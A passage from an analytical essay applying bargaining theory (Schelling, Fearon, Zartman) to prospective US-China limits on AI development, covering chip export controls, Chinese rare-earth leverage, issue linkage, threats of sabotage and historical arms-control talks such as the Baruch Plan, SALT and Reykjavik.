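A permanent sanction may also help the leader by lowering the follower's chance of winning a race. The leader then expects to do better without a deal, so it can ask for more in one. But it would lose some of this advantage if it lifted the sanction as part of a bargain.

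### Schelling on threats and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how a party can gain by limiting its own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and no more than $16,000 to anyone else. The buyer signs a contract with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. Once the seller sees the contract, she knows he will refuse any price above $16,000, and she has no better offer.

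A legislature can do something similar for a president. In November 2026, GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would attach further chip controls to its annual defence bill. If Congress gave Trump no power to waive them, he could truthfully tell Xi that he couldn't relax them. That would help him resist Chinese requests for chips, but it would also prevent him from offering chips in exchange for anything.

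A party that makes a successful threat never has to carry it out. If the threat fails, the party has to either do something it would rather avoid or admit that it was bluffing. By contrast, a party that makes a promise has to keep it when the other side complies.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added that a threat must come with an assurance that the rival will be spared if it complies. Someone who expects to be shot whether or not he stops walking has no reason to stop. Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from acting, from compellence, which aims to make it act. He thought compellence was usually harder, because the rival has to give way in public and the threat needs a deadline. A cap on AI above present levels would mostly require deterrence, while a moratorium would require compellence because the laboratories are already running.

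Chips, minerals, a technical lead and the threat of sabotage can each give one side leverage. Whether they do depends on whether that side would change its behavior if the other side changed its own, whether the other side believes this, what the first side would lose by using them, and how long they last.

### American chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed this by allowing American companies to sell some high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a critical brief from a Washington think tank. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued the following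 month, the Commerce Department now judges each application for chips such as Nvidia's H200 on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse.

The conditions attached to licences are aimed at companies. Under the terms in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot rent the chips remotely. A Chinese company could meet these terms without any change in its government's AI policy.

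The rule of 16 November 2026 covers chips that never enter China. It requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips at full capacity, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate of work assumed earlier, 750 H200s would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the computing power available without a licence is enough for ordinary business use but allows very little frontier training.

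According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the end user has an American parent and the seller files monthly reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials reviewing an application for one of the five countries consider how well that country enforces export controls and cooperates with Washington. The rule therefore gives the United States leverage over Malaysia and Singapore, which can earn easier access to chips by policing their data centres.

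Washington has not said publicly what Beijing could do to get the US chip export rule withdrawn. The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), but coercion in Schelling's sense requires a demand. Bessent also said on 20 November that he "wouldn't anticipate any change" in the policy on H200s, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

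The timing could suggest a bargaining move. Trump was about to leave for Asia, and he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before he meets Xi, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) pointed out. But the administration also faced a scandal at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. American intelligence reportedly suspected her of spying for China. If a government tightens controls to calm its own public, it will struggle to convince a rival that the rival could have avoided them by behaving better.

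Disagreements within the administration also give Chinese officials reason to doubt both American threats to tighten controls and American promises to relax them. Three days before the rule came out, Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for months, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He also said Trump had made clear that China should get nothing above the H100. A week later he named the H200, which has more memory, as the most advanced chip China could buy. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips of roughly that class, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. If the companies had delivered them all, they would be enough for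 about 30 of the 10²⁶-operation runs described earlier, each lasting 100 days.

### How long chip leverage will last

Few of those chips arrived. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese firms, The Straits Times reported. He said the firms were trying to build up their own supply but thought they were probably many years behind. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). If China stops wanting American chips, offering to sell them will give the United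 States little bargaining power.

The low orders are weaker evidence of this than they look, because Beijing itself has limited the imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that China was approving purchases one at a time. ByteDance and Tencent had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips each, but most of these had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. That restriction would make little sense if the companies didn't want the chips. Nvidia and AMD had also asked Washington for permission to sell more than 3.4 million chips to firms with Chinese ties. Nvidia stopped all H200 shipments to China in November, so sales figures since then don't measure demand.

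China is giving up some computing power now so that the United States will have less leverage over it later. Kyle Chan told The Korea Times that the biggest change since 2022 was China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. He found it strange that the readouts of the September summit did not mention export controls, since Xi had regularly raised them with Biden.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference American policy could still make. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese firms at home or abroad. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, the US government stops chip smuggling, cuts off remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

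| American policy | US multiple of Chinese computing power, 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These figures also show roughly what relaxing the controls would be worth to Beijing. If Chinese production grows slowly, moving from strict controls to sales would raise China's computing power in 2030 from a seventeenth of the American total to a fifth, more than tripling it. If production grows quickly, the same change would raise it from a fifth to a third, an increase of about 1.7 times. These multiples assume that the American total is the same under both policies, which is only approximately right. The concession therefore loses much of its value if Chinese production grows quickly, but it would still be worth having.

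It is disputed whether controls speed up those factories. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* says there is a real debate over whether denying chips to China slows it down or gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, and accuses the administration of skipping that debate and selling access for revenue. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, argues that letting Chinese developers use data centres abroad drew business away from China's own chipmakers. On that view, the November rule makes American leverage run out sooner.

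Supporters of controls see the lead in computing power as the basis for any future deal. If China could match American computing power without an agreement, it would have less reason to accept limits. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, a competitor of Chinese laboratories, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges democracies not to squander their advantage. The Hindustan Times column mentions a Reuters report that the new restrictions were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks, although that is a very short time to measure such an effect.

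Supporters of export controls are probably right that the controls leave China worse off if there is no agreement. But the United States can use the controls as leverage only if it is willing to relax them. Many supporters want to keep them whatever China does, because they think the controls themselves make the United States safer. They may be right about that too, but then they should expect the controls to slow China down, not to win concessions from it.

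### Chinese controls on minerals

China's best-known leverage comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for products such as electric motors and missiles. China controls 91 percent of rare-earth refining and 94 percent of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a repost of financial news. China also dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors, satellites and weapons.

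Beijing showed in 2025 that it would use its position in rare earths as leverage, which makes its later threats easier to believe. It required licences to export several rare earths in April, and by May Ford had stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. China announced much wider controls in October and suspended them a month later as part of a truce. GZERO Media credits "massive – and effective" Chinese retaliation with making Trump back down in the trade war.

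The suspensions also make the threat conditional. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended its pause on the wider controls only until 10 January while it negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Washington therefore knows when the controls are due to return and what it might do to prevent that, whereas a permanent repeal would have given up Beijing's leverage. The United States has used similar temporary suspensions for some of its own trade measures, but the November chip rule has no expiry date.

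China was less precise about how it would respond to that rule. Its Commerce Ministry said China would "take countermeasures" if the American side insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The statement did not name a countermeasure or a date. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, and five days later Beijing extended through January its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. Beijing may have been saving its strongest measure for later. Still, Washington tightened the chip controls without losing its mineral supply, at least for a while, and may expect to do so again.

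China's mineral controls lose it some sales, but their main drawback is that they encourage customers to find other suppliers. When China held back shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan began investing in other suppliers, and over the next decade or so it reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. In November 2026 Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to rely less on "any single foreign supplier", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. He has also claimed the United States will catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this overly optimistic and expects Chinese dominance to last until at least 2030. A limit on AI that took years to negotiate could easily outlast that dominance.

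### How the trade truce links issues

The truce is an example of issue linkage, or trading concessions on different subjects. Linkage can produce a deal when separate negotiations on each subject would not. It can also use up a concession that a government might have wanted to trade for something else. The invented numbers in the example below show how much each concession would help or hurt a country's position.

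| Concession | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| The US relaxes a chip control | −2 | +5 |
| China supplies minerals freely | +5 | −2 |
| China accepts a limit on its AI | +3 | −4 |

Neither country would make any of these concessions for nothing. If the United States trades chips for minerals, each side gains 3. If it trades chips for the limit on AI, each gains 1. It can't get both for the same chips, because China would then gain 5 and give up 6. The United States would take the minerals, and China would go on building AI without a limit. To get both the minerals and the limit, the United States would have to add something else that China wanted, such as a tariff cut.

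Actual negotiations have followed the first of these exchanges fairly closely. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States and China agreed to what TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a "freeze-for-freeze". China paused its new rare-earth restrictions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended American blacklists to the affiliates of listed companies. The deal also included Chinese soybean purchases but did not cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200.

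Washington and Beijing have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Announcing the extension in September, Bessent said the two sides had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was meeting its target for soybeans but falling short on other farm products. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust. Small trades let each side test the other, but if the two governments exchange their most valuable concessions for farm goods and minerals, they will have less left to offer for limits on AI.

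Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes export controls as evolving from a narrow security tool into an instrument of trade policy. This change makes it easier for the president to include them in a bargain. But he has shown that he will relax some of them for money or minerals, which makes it harder to claim that they protect the country from a grave danger.

### Whether anyone has offered chips for restraint on AI

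On the public record, neither the United States nor China has offered chips or minerals in exchange for limits on AI. China paused its mineral controls in return for trade terms and the suspension of the US affiliates rule. The United States approved sales of H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little in return.

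The two sides had an obvious opportunity for such an exchange before Xi's visit to Washington in September, because each wanted something the other could supply. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a newsletter summarising reports from Nikkei and Reuters, says the Americans wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and an end to the copying of American models. China wanted looser export controls, and had separately asked for access to the fast memory that AI chips need. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken all export controls "that are national security issues" off the table during the trade talks, according to The Korea Times. Officials discussed the AI dialogue alongside trade without making either depend on the other.

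The two governments could have made private offers, and the dialogue and incident channel required such small concessions that neither side needed much in return. A limit on development would require much larger ones. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by a philosopher and a law professor (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" China to get a deal in which both countries slow down. The paper was published in October. The November rule imposed one such restriction, so for that restriction Washington would now have to offer relief instead of making a threat. It would also have to persuade Beijing that the relief would last, even though American chip policy has changed direction twice in a year.

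The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues against any package deal and for discussing AI safety separately from the two governments' economic rivalry, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. A demand for restraint backed by chip controls would seem to confirm that warning. A linked deal could also collapse over an issue unrelated to AI, such as farm purchases.

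This is a good argument for keeping the lower rungs separate from negotiations over chips and trade. Both sides benefit from a working incident channel, so neither should have to make concessions on chips to get one. But if a cap requires the follower to give up its chance of catching up, the follower will want compensation, most obviously in technology and trade. Governments that refuse to link the subjects may be able to agree only on measures that require them to give up almost nothing.

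### What the American lead can buy

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Measuring the lead in months can be more informative than the 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' best models mentioned earlier, because a small difference in test scores may take a long time to close. However, the seven-month figure is an average over past models, and laboratories do not publish everything they have built.

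A technical lead leaves the United States better off if there is no agreement, but it gives Washington leverage only if Washington makes its use of the lead depend on what China does. A threat to speed up isn't credible if American companies are already going as fast as they can, but Washington can promise to slow down, or to share safety research and testing methods, in return for Chinese restraint.

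A promise to slow down would erode the United States' lead if China did not reciprocate. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace while China continues as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. Slower publication in America also slows the Chinese developers who learn from American work, and without that effect the lead would disappear sooner.

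According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others make a similar argument for chip controls. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. They argue that if this becomes powerful and dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too, and that chip controls can slow China without its consent. Nvidia's Huang and his allies, who also had an obvious commercial interest, instead saw self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress and wanted to keep China dependent on American chips.

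If controls did slow China on their own, the United States could use the extra time for safety work without a treaty. But it might instead decide that it no longer needed one and keep racing. Its lead makes China more interested in a deal and the United States less interested, which can eliminate the bargaining range, as in the earlier calculations.

### Threats to disable a rival's programme

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of leverage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that rivals could sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter every state from trying. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured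 destruction, and claimed that it already roughly described the major powers' position.

In principle, the threat of attack applies only to a state that takes its AI development too far. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this clearer by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing. They argue that the prospect of attack prevents a race, whereas Katzke and Futerman regard it mainly as a reason to fear one.

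An extension of Aarne and Petrie's model suggests which side would find a threat of sabotage useful. In their example, racing is worth 0.27 to the follower. Suppose that successful sabotage would restore equality, worth 1, and that a failed attempt would start a war that leaves the follower with nothing. The follower would then prefer sabotage if its chance of success were above 27 percent. The leader values racing at 1.08, more than the 1 it would get from equality, so it would not attack at any odds. The threat is therefore most credible from the losing side, which can use it to demand better terms.

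The result changes quickly if sabotage only delays the leader. If a successful attack caused a delay of about a year and was worth 0.5 to the follower, the follower would need a 54 percent chance of success. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that states have a poor view of each other's progress and could not count on an attack to stop a project for long. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because a government knows when missiles have struck its cities.

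A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects must also decide which advances it will not tolerate. AI improves through many small steps, and the state may not know which of them matters until it is too late to act. But if it acts on suspicion, it may attack an ordinary commercial project and start a war with a nuclear power. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether such threats would make the competition more stable. Defenders of these threats can reply that nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines, and that even a modest chance of sabotage might discourage a state from risking an enormous investment.

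Schelling's point about assurance is harder to answer. A state that stops short of the line wants to know that its rivals will leave its data centres alone. But sabotage depends on secret preparation, and a rival that has gained access to a facility remains tempted to use it. The threatened state would also harden or disperse its computers, which would weaken the threat over time and make inspection more difficult if the two sides later agreed on a cap.

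## Impasse: why talks stall and what restarts them

Talks can stall even when a government has plenty of leverage. In an impasse, no party will change its position, so there is no agreement. Impasses have several causes, and outsiders often can't tell which one is responsible.

Suppose Aruna's house is still unsold after a year. Perhaps Mohan won't pay her minimum of £50,000, so there is no bargaining range. Theorists call this deadlock, although newspapers use the word for any stalled talks. Perhaps he would pay up to £70,000 but is offering £55,000, while she is asking for £65,000, and each is waiting for the other to give in. They are then holding out over how to divide the gain from a sale. Or perhaps Mohan doesn't want the house and makes offers only to please his wife, who wants to move.

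A deadline might get Aruna and Mohan to settle if they are holding out for a better price. If no price suits both, a deadline would only end the talks sooner. They would need something new, such as a cheaper mortgage that lets Mohan pay more. If Mohan is only pretending to want a deal, he will respond to a lower price by looking for another excuse. Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to offer a rival more, wait, or give up.

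### Why governments bluff

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting. Whatever result they expect from a war, they could agree to it beforehand and avoid those losses. He therefore rejected the common assumption that rational states can be in a true deadlock, with no settlement that both prefer to war. He found two convincing reasons why they might still fail to settle. A state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal. Governments also have private information about their strength and determination, and reasons to lie about it.

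A government can't find out whether its rival would fight just by asking. If a government could get a better offer by declaring that it would fight, every government would declare it, including those that would back down. The other side would then learn nothing from the declaration. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. A signal is more informative if a bluffer would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it also makes war more likely.

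In talks about AI, an American official can say that the United States would rather race than accept an equal cap, and a Chinese official can say that China no longer needs American chips, without giving anything up. China's limits on imports of the H200 are better evidence of its patience, because they deprive its own companies of computing power.

Fearon's reason for ruling out deadlock doesn't fully apply to AI. In his model, states divide something of fixed value, and war only destroys part of it. In Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race, winning can be worth so much that no agreement can satisfy both sides. Overconfidence can have the same effect. If winning is worth 1.5 units and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, each state values the race at 1.35 units times its own estimate of its chance of winning. An agreement gives them two units to share. If the United States puts its chance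 at 80 percent and China puts its own above 68 percent, at least one of them must be overconfident, and no agreement can satisfy both.

If both sides put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent, the multiplier falls to 1.05, and their two estimates would have to add up to more than 190 percent to rule out a deal. A shared fear of catastrophe therefore makes a deal possible even between very overconfident governments.

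According to Fearon, fully rational governments with the same information would agree about their chances, so a disagreement must come from secrets or imperfect reasoning. They could in principle share what they know, but a laboratory that revealed its best unreleased model to prove its lead might help a rival copy it.

### Why a lasting deal takes longer to reach

Scholars of cooperation had long argued that states keep agreements more readily when they expect to deal with each other for many years, because a state that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that if a deal will last for decades, so will any advantage in its terms, which gives each side more reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

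In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both deals are better than none, but each state prefers a different one and waits for the other to concede. A year of cooperation is worth one unit, which they divide. Let c₁ and c₂ be what a year without agreement costs each state, r the rate at which they discount the future, and d how much more each gets from its preferred deal than from the other. If neither concedes at once, the average wait is:

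d / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)]

The first row below is Fearon's own example, in which the states have a 63 percent chance of settling within a year. The other rows apply his formula to different values.

| Discount rate | Yearly cost of no agreement, to each | Difference between the deals | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2% | 5 | 1 | 5 years |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 25 years |
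| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 6 months |

The wait is longer when governments care more about the distant future or suffer less in the meantime, and shorter when the rival proposals are more alike. The figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model also allows one state to give in immediately. It leaves out compromises between the two proposals, and Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can split the difference in many ways.

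Trade negotiations fit the pattern fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. By contrast, central banks often agree quickly to support a currency for a few weeks, when neither side can gain much by waiting.

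A permanent cap on AI would therefore be harder to conclude than a one-year halt, even if both froze the same laboratories on the first day. But the parties to a short deal have to bargain again when it expires, and this is a bigger problem if their relative strength is changing. Tingley argues in later work on the same problem that a party that expects to be weaker in future talks has more reason to choose conflict now if it cares about the future. China might accept a one-year halt more easily than a permanent one, but the United States would worry about how strong China's chip industry would be at renewal.

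The same model explains some insincere talks. If governments expect that no deal would hold, they have no reason to haggle over terms. Fearon predicted that they would instead discuss how to monitor an agreement, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all.

American policy in the 1950s could fit under any of these headings. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. A month later he supported President Dwight Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection, largely to deflect public and allied pressure for arms control. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any deal they could imagine with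 Moscow, which would make the impasse a deadlock. Fearon read Dulles as holding out because he knew the race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire first. They eventually did, after more than 30 years and at least one crisis that could have ended in nuclear war.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began while only the United States had them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how officials and scientists wanted to prevent destructive uses and an arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. In March 1946 the American government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate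 punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Harry Truman had chosen as negotiator, changed the plan before presenting it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay.

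Each government wanted the other to take the bigger risk first. A forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise" to disarm later, and it must have looked roughly that way from Moscow. Under the Gromyko proposal, Washington would have given up its monopoly in return for a ban it could not check. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

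In principle, the United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed to take smaller steps at the same time. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and foreign inspectors would have exposed it. He seems to have wanted a bomb of his own before he accepted any control. The Americans thought they had time to wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb, and in 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953. A more accurate estimate would have given Washington more reason to make a deal, because its monopoly would have been worth less.

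In 1946 there were probably no terms that both governments would have accepted, at least as they saw their interests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published as the second round of strategic arms talks approached, called the plan "an early, serious attempt". That is fair to the people who designed it, but it is less clear that either delegation expected the other to accept its proposal.

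### Missiles with several warheads, 1969 to 1972

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the United States was ahead in a new technology, the MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads, each to a different target. The United States had first tested MIRVs in flight in August 1968, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

In April 1970 the Americans proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections, but not their production. This would have stopped the Soviets from developing a weapon that the United States had already tested and could keep manufacturing. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, and rejected on-site inspections. This would have let them catch up in testing while the Americans could not deploy their new warheads. Each side left out the restriction that would have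 limited it most, and could be fairly sure that the other would refuse its proposal.

Fear of cheating made it harder to agree on limits for missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), since satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Fearon argues, however, that monitoring was not the main obstacle in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a whole. The delegations argued longest about which missiles to count, how many to allow, and where each side could place its missile defences. A ban on MIRV flight tests would also have been easier to monitor than a ban on production. The US Senate voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for a mutual freeze on new strategic weapons, but the administration began deploying missiles with three warheads that June.

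The agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but put no limit on warheads. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and soon began to deploy them. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could eventually carry as many as ten warheads each, so by the late 1970s American officials feared a first strike on their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

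In hindsight, a ban on MIRVs would probably have left both countries better off, so a bargaining range existed. The Americans held out because going without a ban seemed to do them little harm while they were ahead. Their lead lasted about five years. Negotiating the MIRV limits in the SALT II treaty took longer than that, and the Senate never approved the treaty after the two sides signed it in 1979.

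### Reykjavik, October 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to a much larger agreement. They discussed halving their strategic weapons within five years. Reagan wanted to eliminate all ballistic missiles over the following five years, while Gorbachev wanted to eliminate all strategic weapons. Under the proposals, neither country would withdraw from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences during those ten years.

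The talks failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to build a missile shield partly in space. Gorbachev insisted that research and testing on space weapons stay inside laboratories. Reagan wouldn't accept the word "laboratories" because he thought it would kill the programme. He offered to share the technology once it worked, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. Reagan may well have meant the offer, but he had no way to make it believable.

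Both leaders wanted a deal and had found terms on missiles that each preferred to an unlimited arms race. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev had made everything depend on the dispute over the American missile shield, whose importance both men probably overestimated. The United States never deployed the shield and ended the programme in 1993. Even without that dispute, a plan to abolish ballistic missiles might not have survived opposition from the American military and from allies such as Margaret Thatcher.

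Issue linkage at Reykjavik let a single disagreement block several agreements that were within reach. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the link between medium-range missiles and space weapons, and that December he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. The START treaty of 1991 used warhead and launcher limits that the delegations had worked out in Reykjavik.

### What stands in the way of a US-China limit

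Washington and Beijing have agreed on two small measures, the dialogue and the incident channel, though they were slow to set them up. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that this was feasible because the measures restrain neither country's AI and do not change the balance of power between them.

Neither the US nor China has publicly proposed a limit on AI development, so it is too early to say that they are holding out over the terms of one. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials had wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. They hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's September visit. After many delays, AI was instead one item in a meeting between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng about trade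 and other subjects. If either government wanted to find out whether a limit was possible, it would probably have sent technical experts to talks by now.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more optimistic before the summit. He suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached an AI deal, and said that it would be "like a one-page document". He may be right about the length, but even a short agreement can be hard to reach, as the disagreement over one word at Reykjavik showed.

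One obstacle is what each side believes about the race. Trump said in September, according to CBS News, that the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people thought two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Epoch AI estimated an average lead of seven months. Trump may have better information, or he may be exaggerating, as Fearon would expect of someone who could gain from it. Either way, his remarks give Beijing little reason to lower its own expectations.

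Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a similar problem on the Chinese side. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported. If Washington expects to stay ahead and Beijing expects to overtake it, each will want more from a limit than the other will give. The same overconfidence eliminated the bargaining range in the earlier calculation.

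Two other specialists quoted by VOA were more hopeful about what small results could lead to. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted each country to start by explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. McGuire also thought dialogue could help the governments understand the dangers. The three differ mainly in how much they expect dialogue to achieve. Talking about risk could bring the two sides closer if they are far apart because they judge the danger differently, but it will change very little if both already understand the danger and want to win anyway.

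McGuire is probably right for now, since neither leader has shown interest in a limit. But it would also fit the facts if both governments expected a limit to be unenforceable and had settled for vague commitments, as Fearon's model predicts. Serious technical talks about monitoring would suggest that enforcement was the real problem. If China offered a specific cap and the United States made a counteroffer, that would be some progress, because it would show that the two had started to hold out for better terms.

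### Hurting stalemates

The political scientist I. William Zartman proposed in the 1980s that conflicts become "ripe" for negotiation under two conditions. The parties must be in a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither can win by escalating and both find it painful. They must also see a way out, meaning that each senses the other is willing to look for a settlement too. By 1988, for example, South African forces and their Cuban and Angolan opponents had fought to an expensive standstill in southern Angola. That December their governments agreed on a Cuban withdrawal and independence for Namibia.

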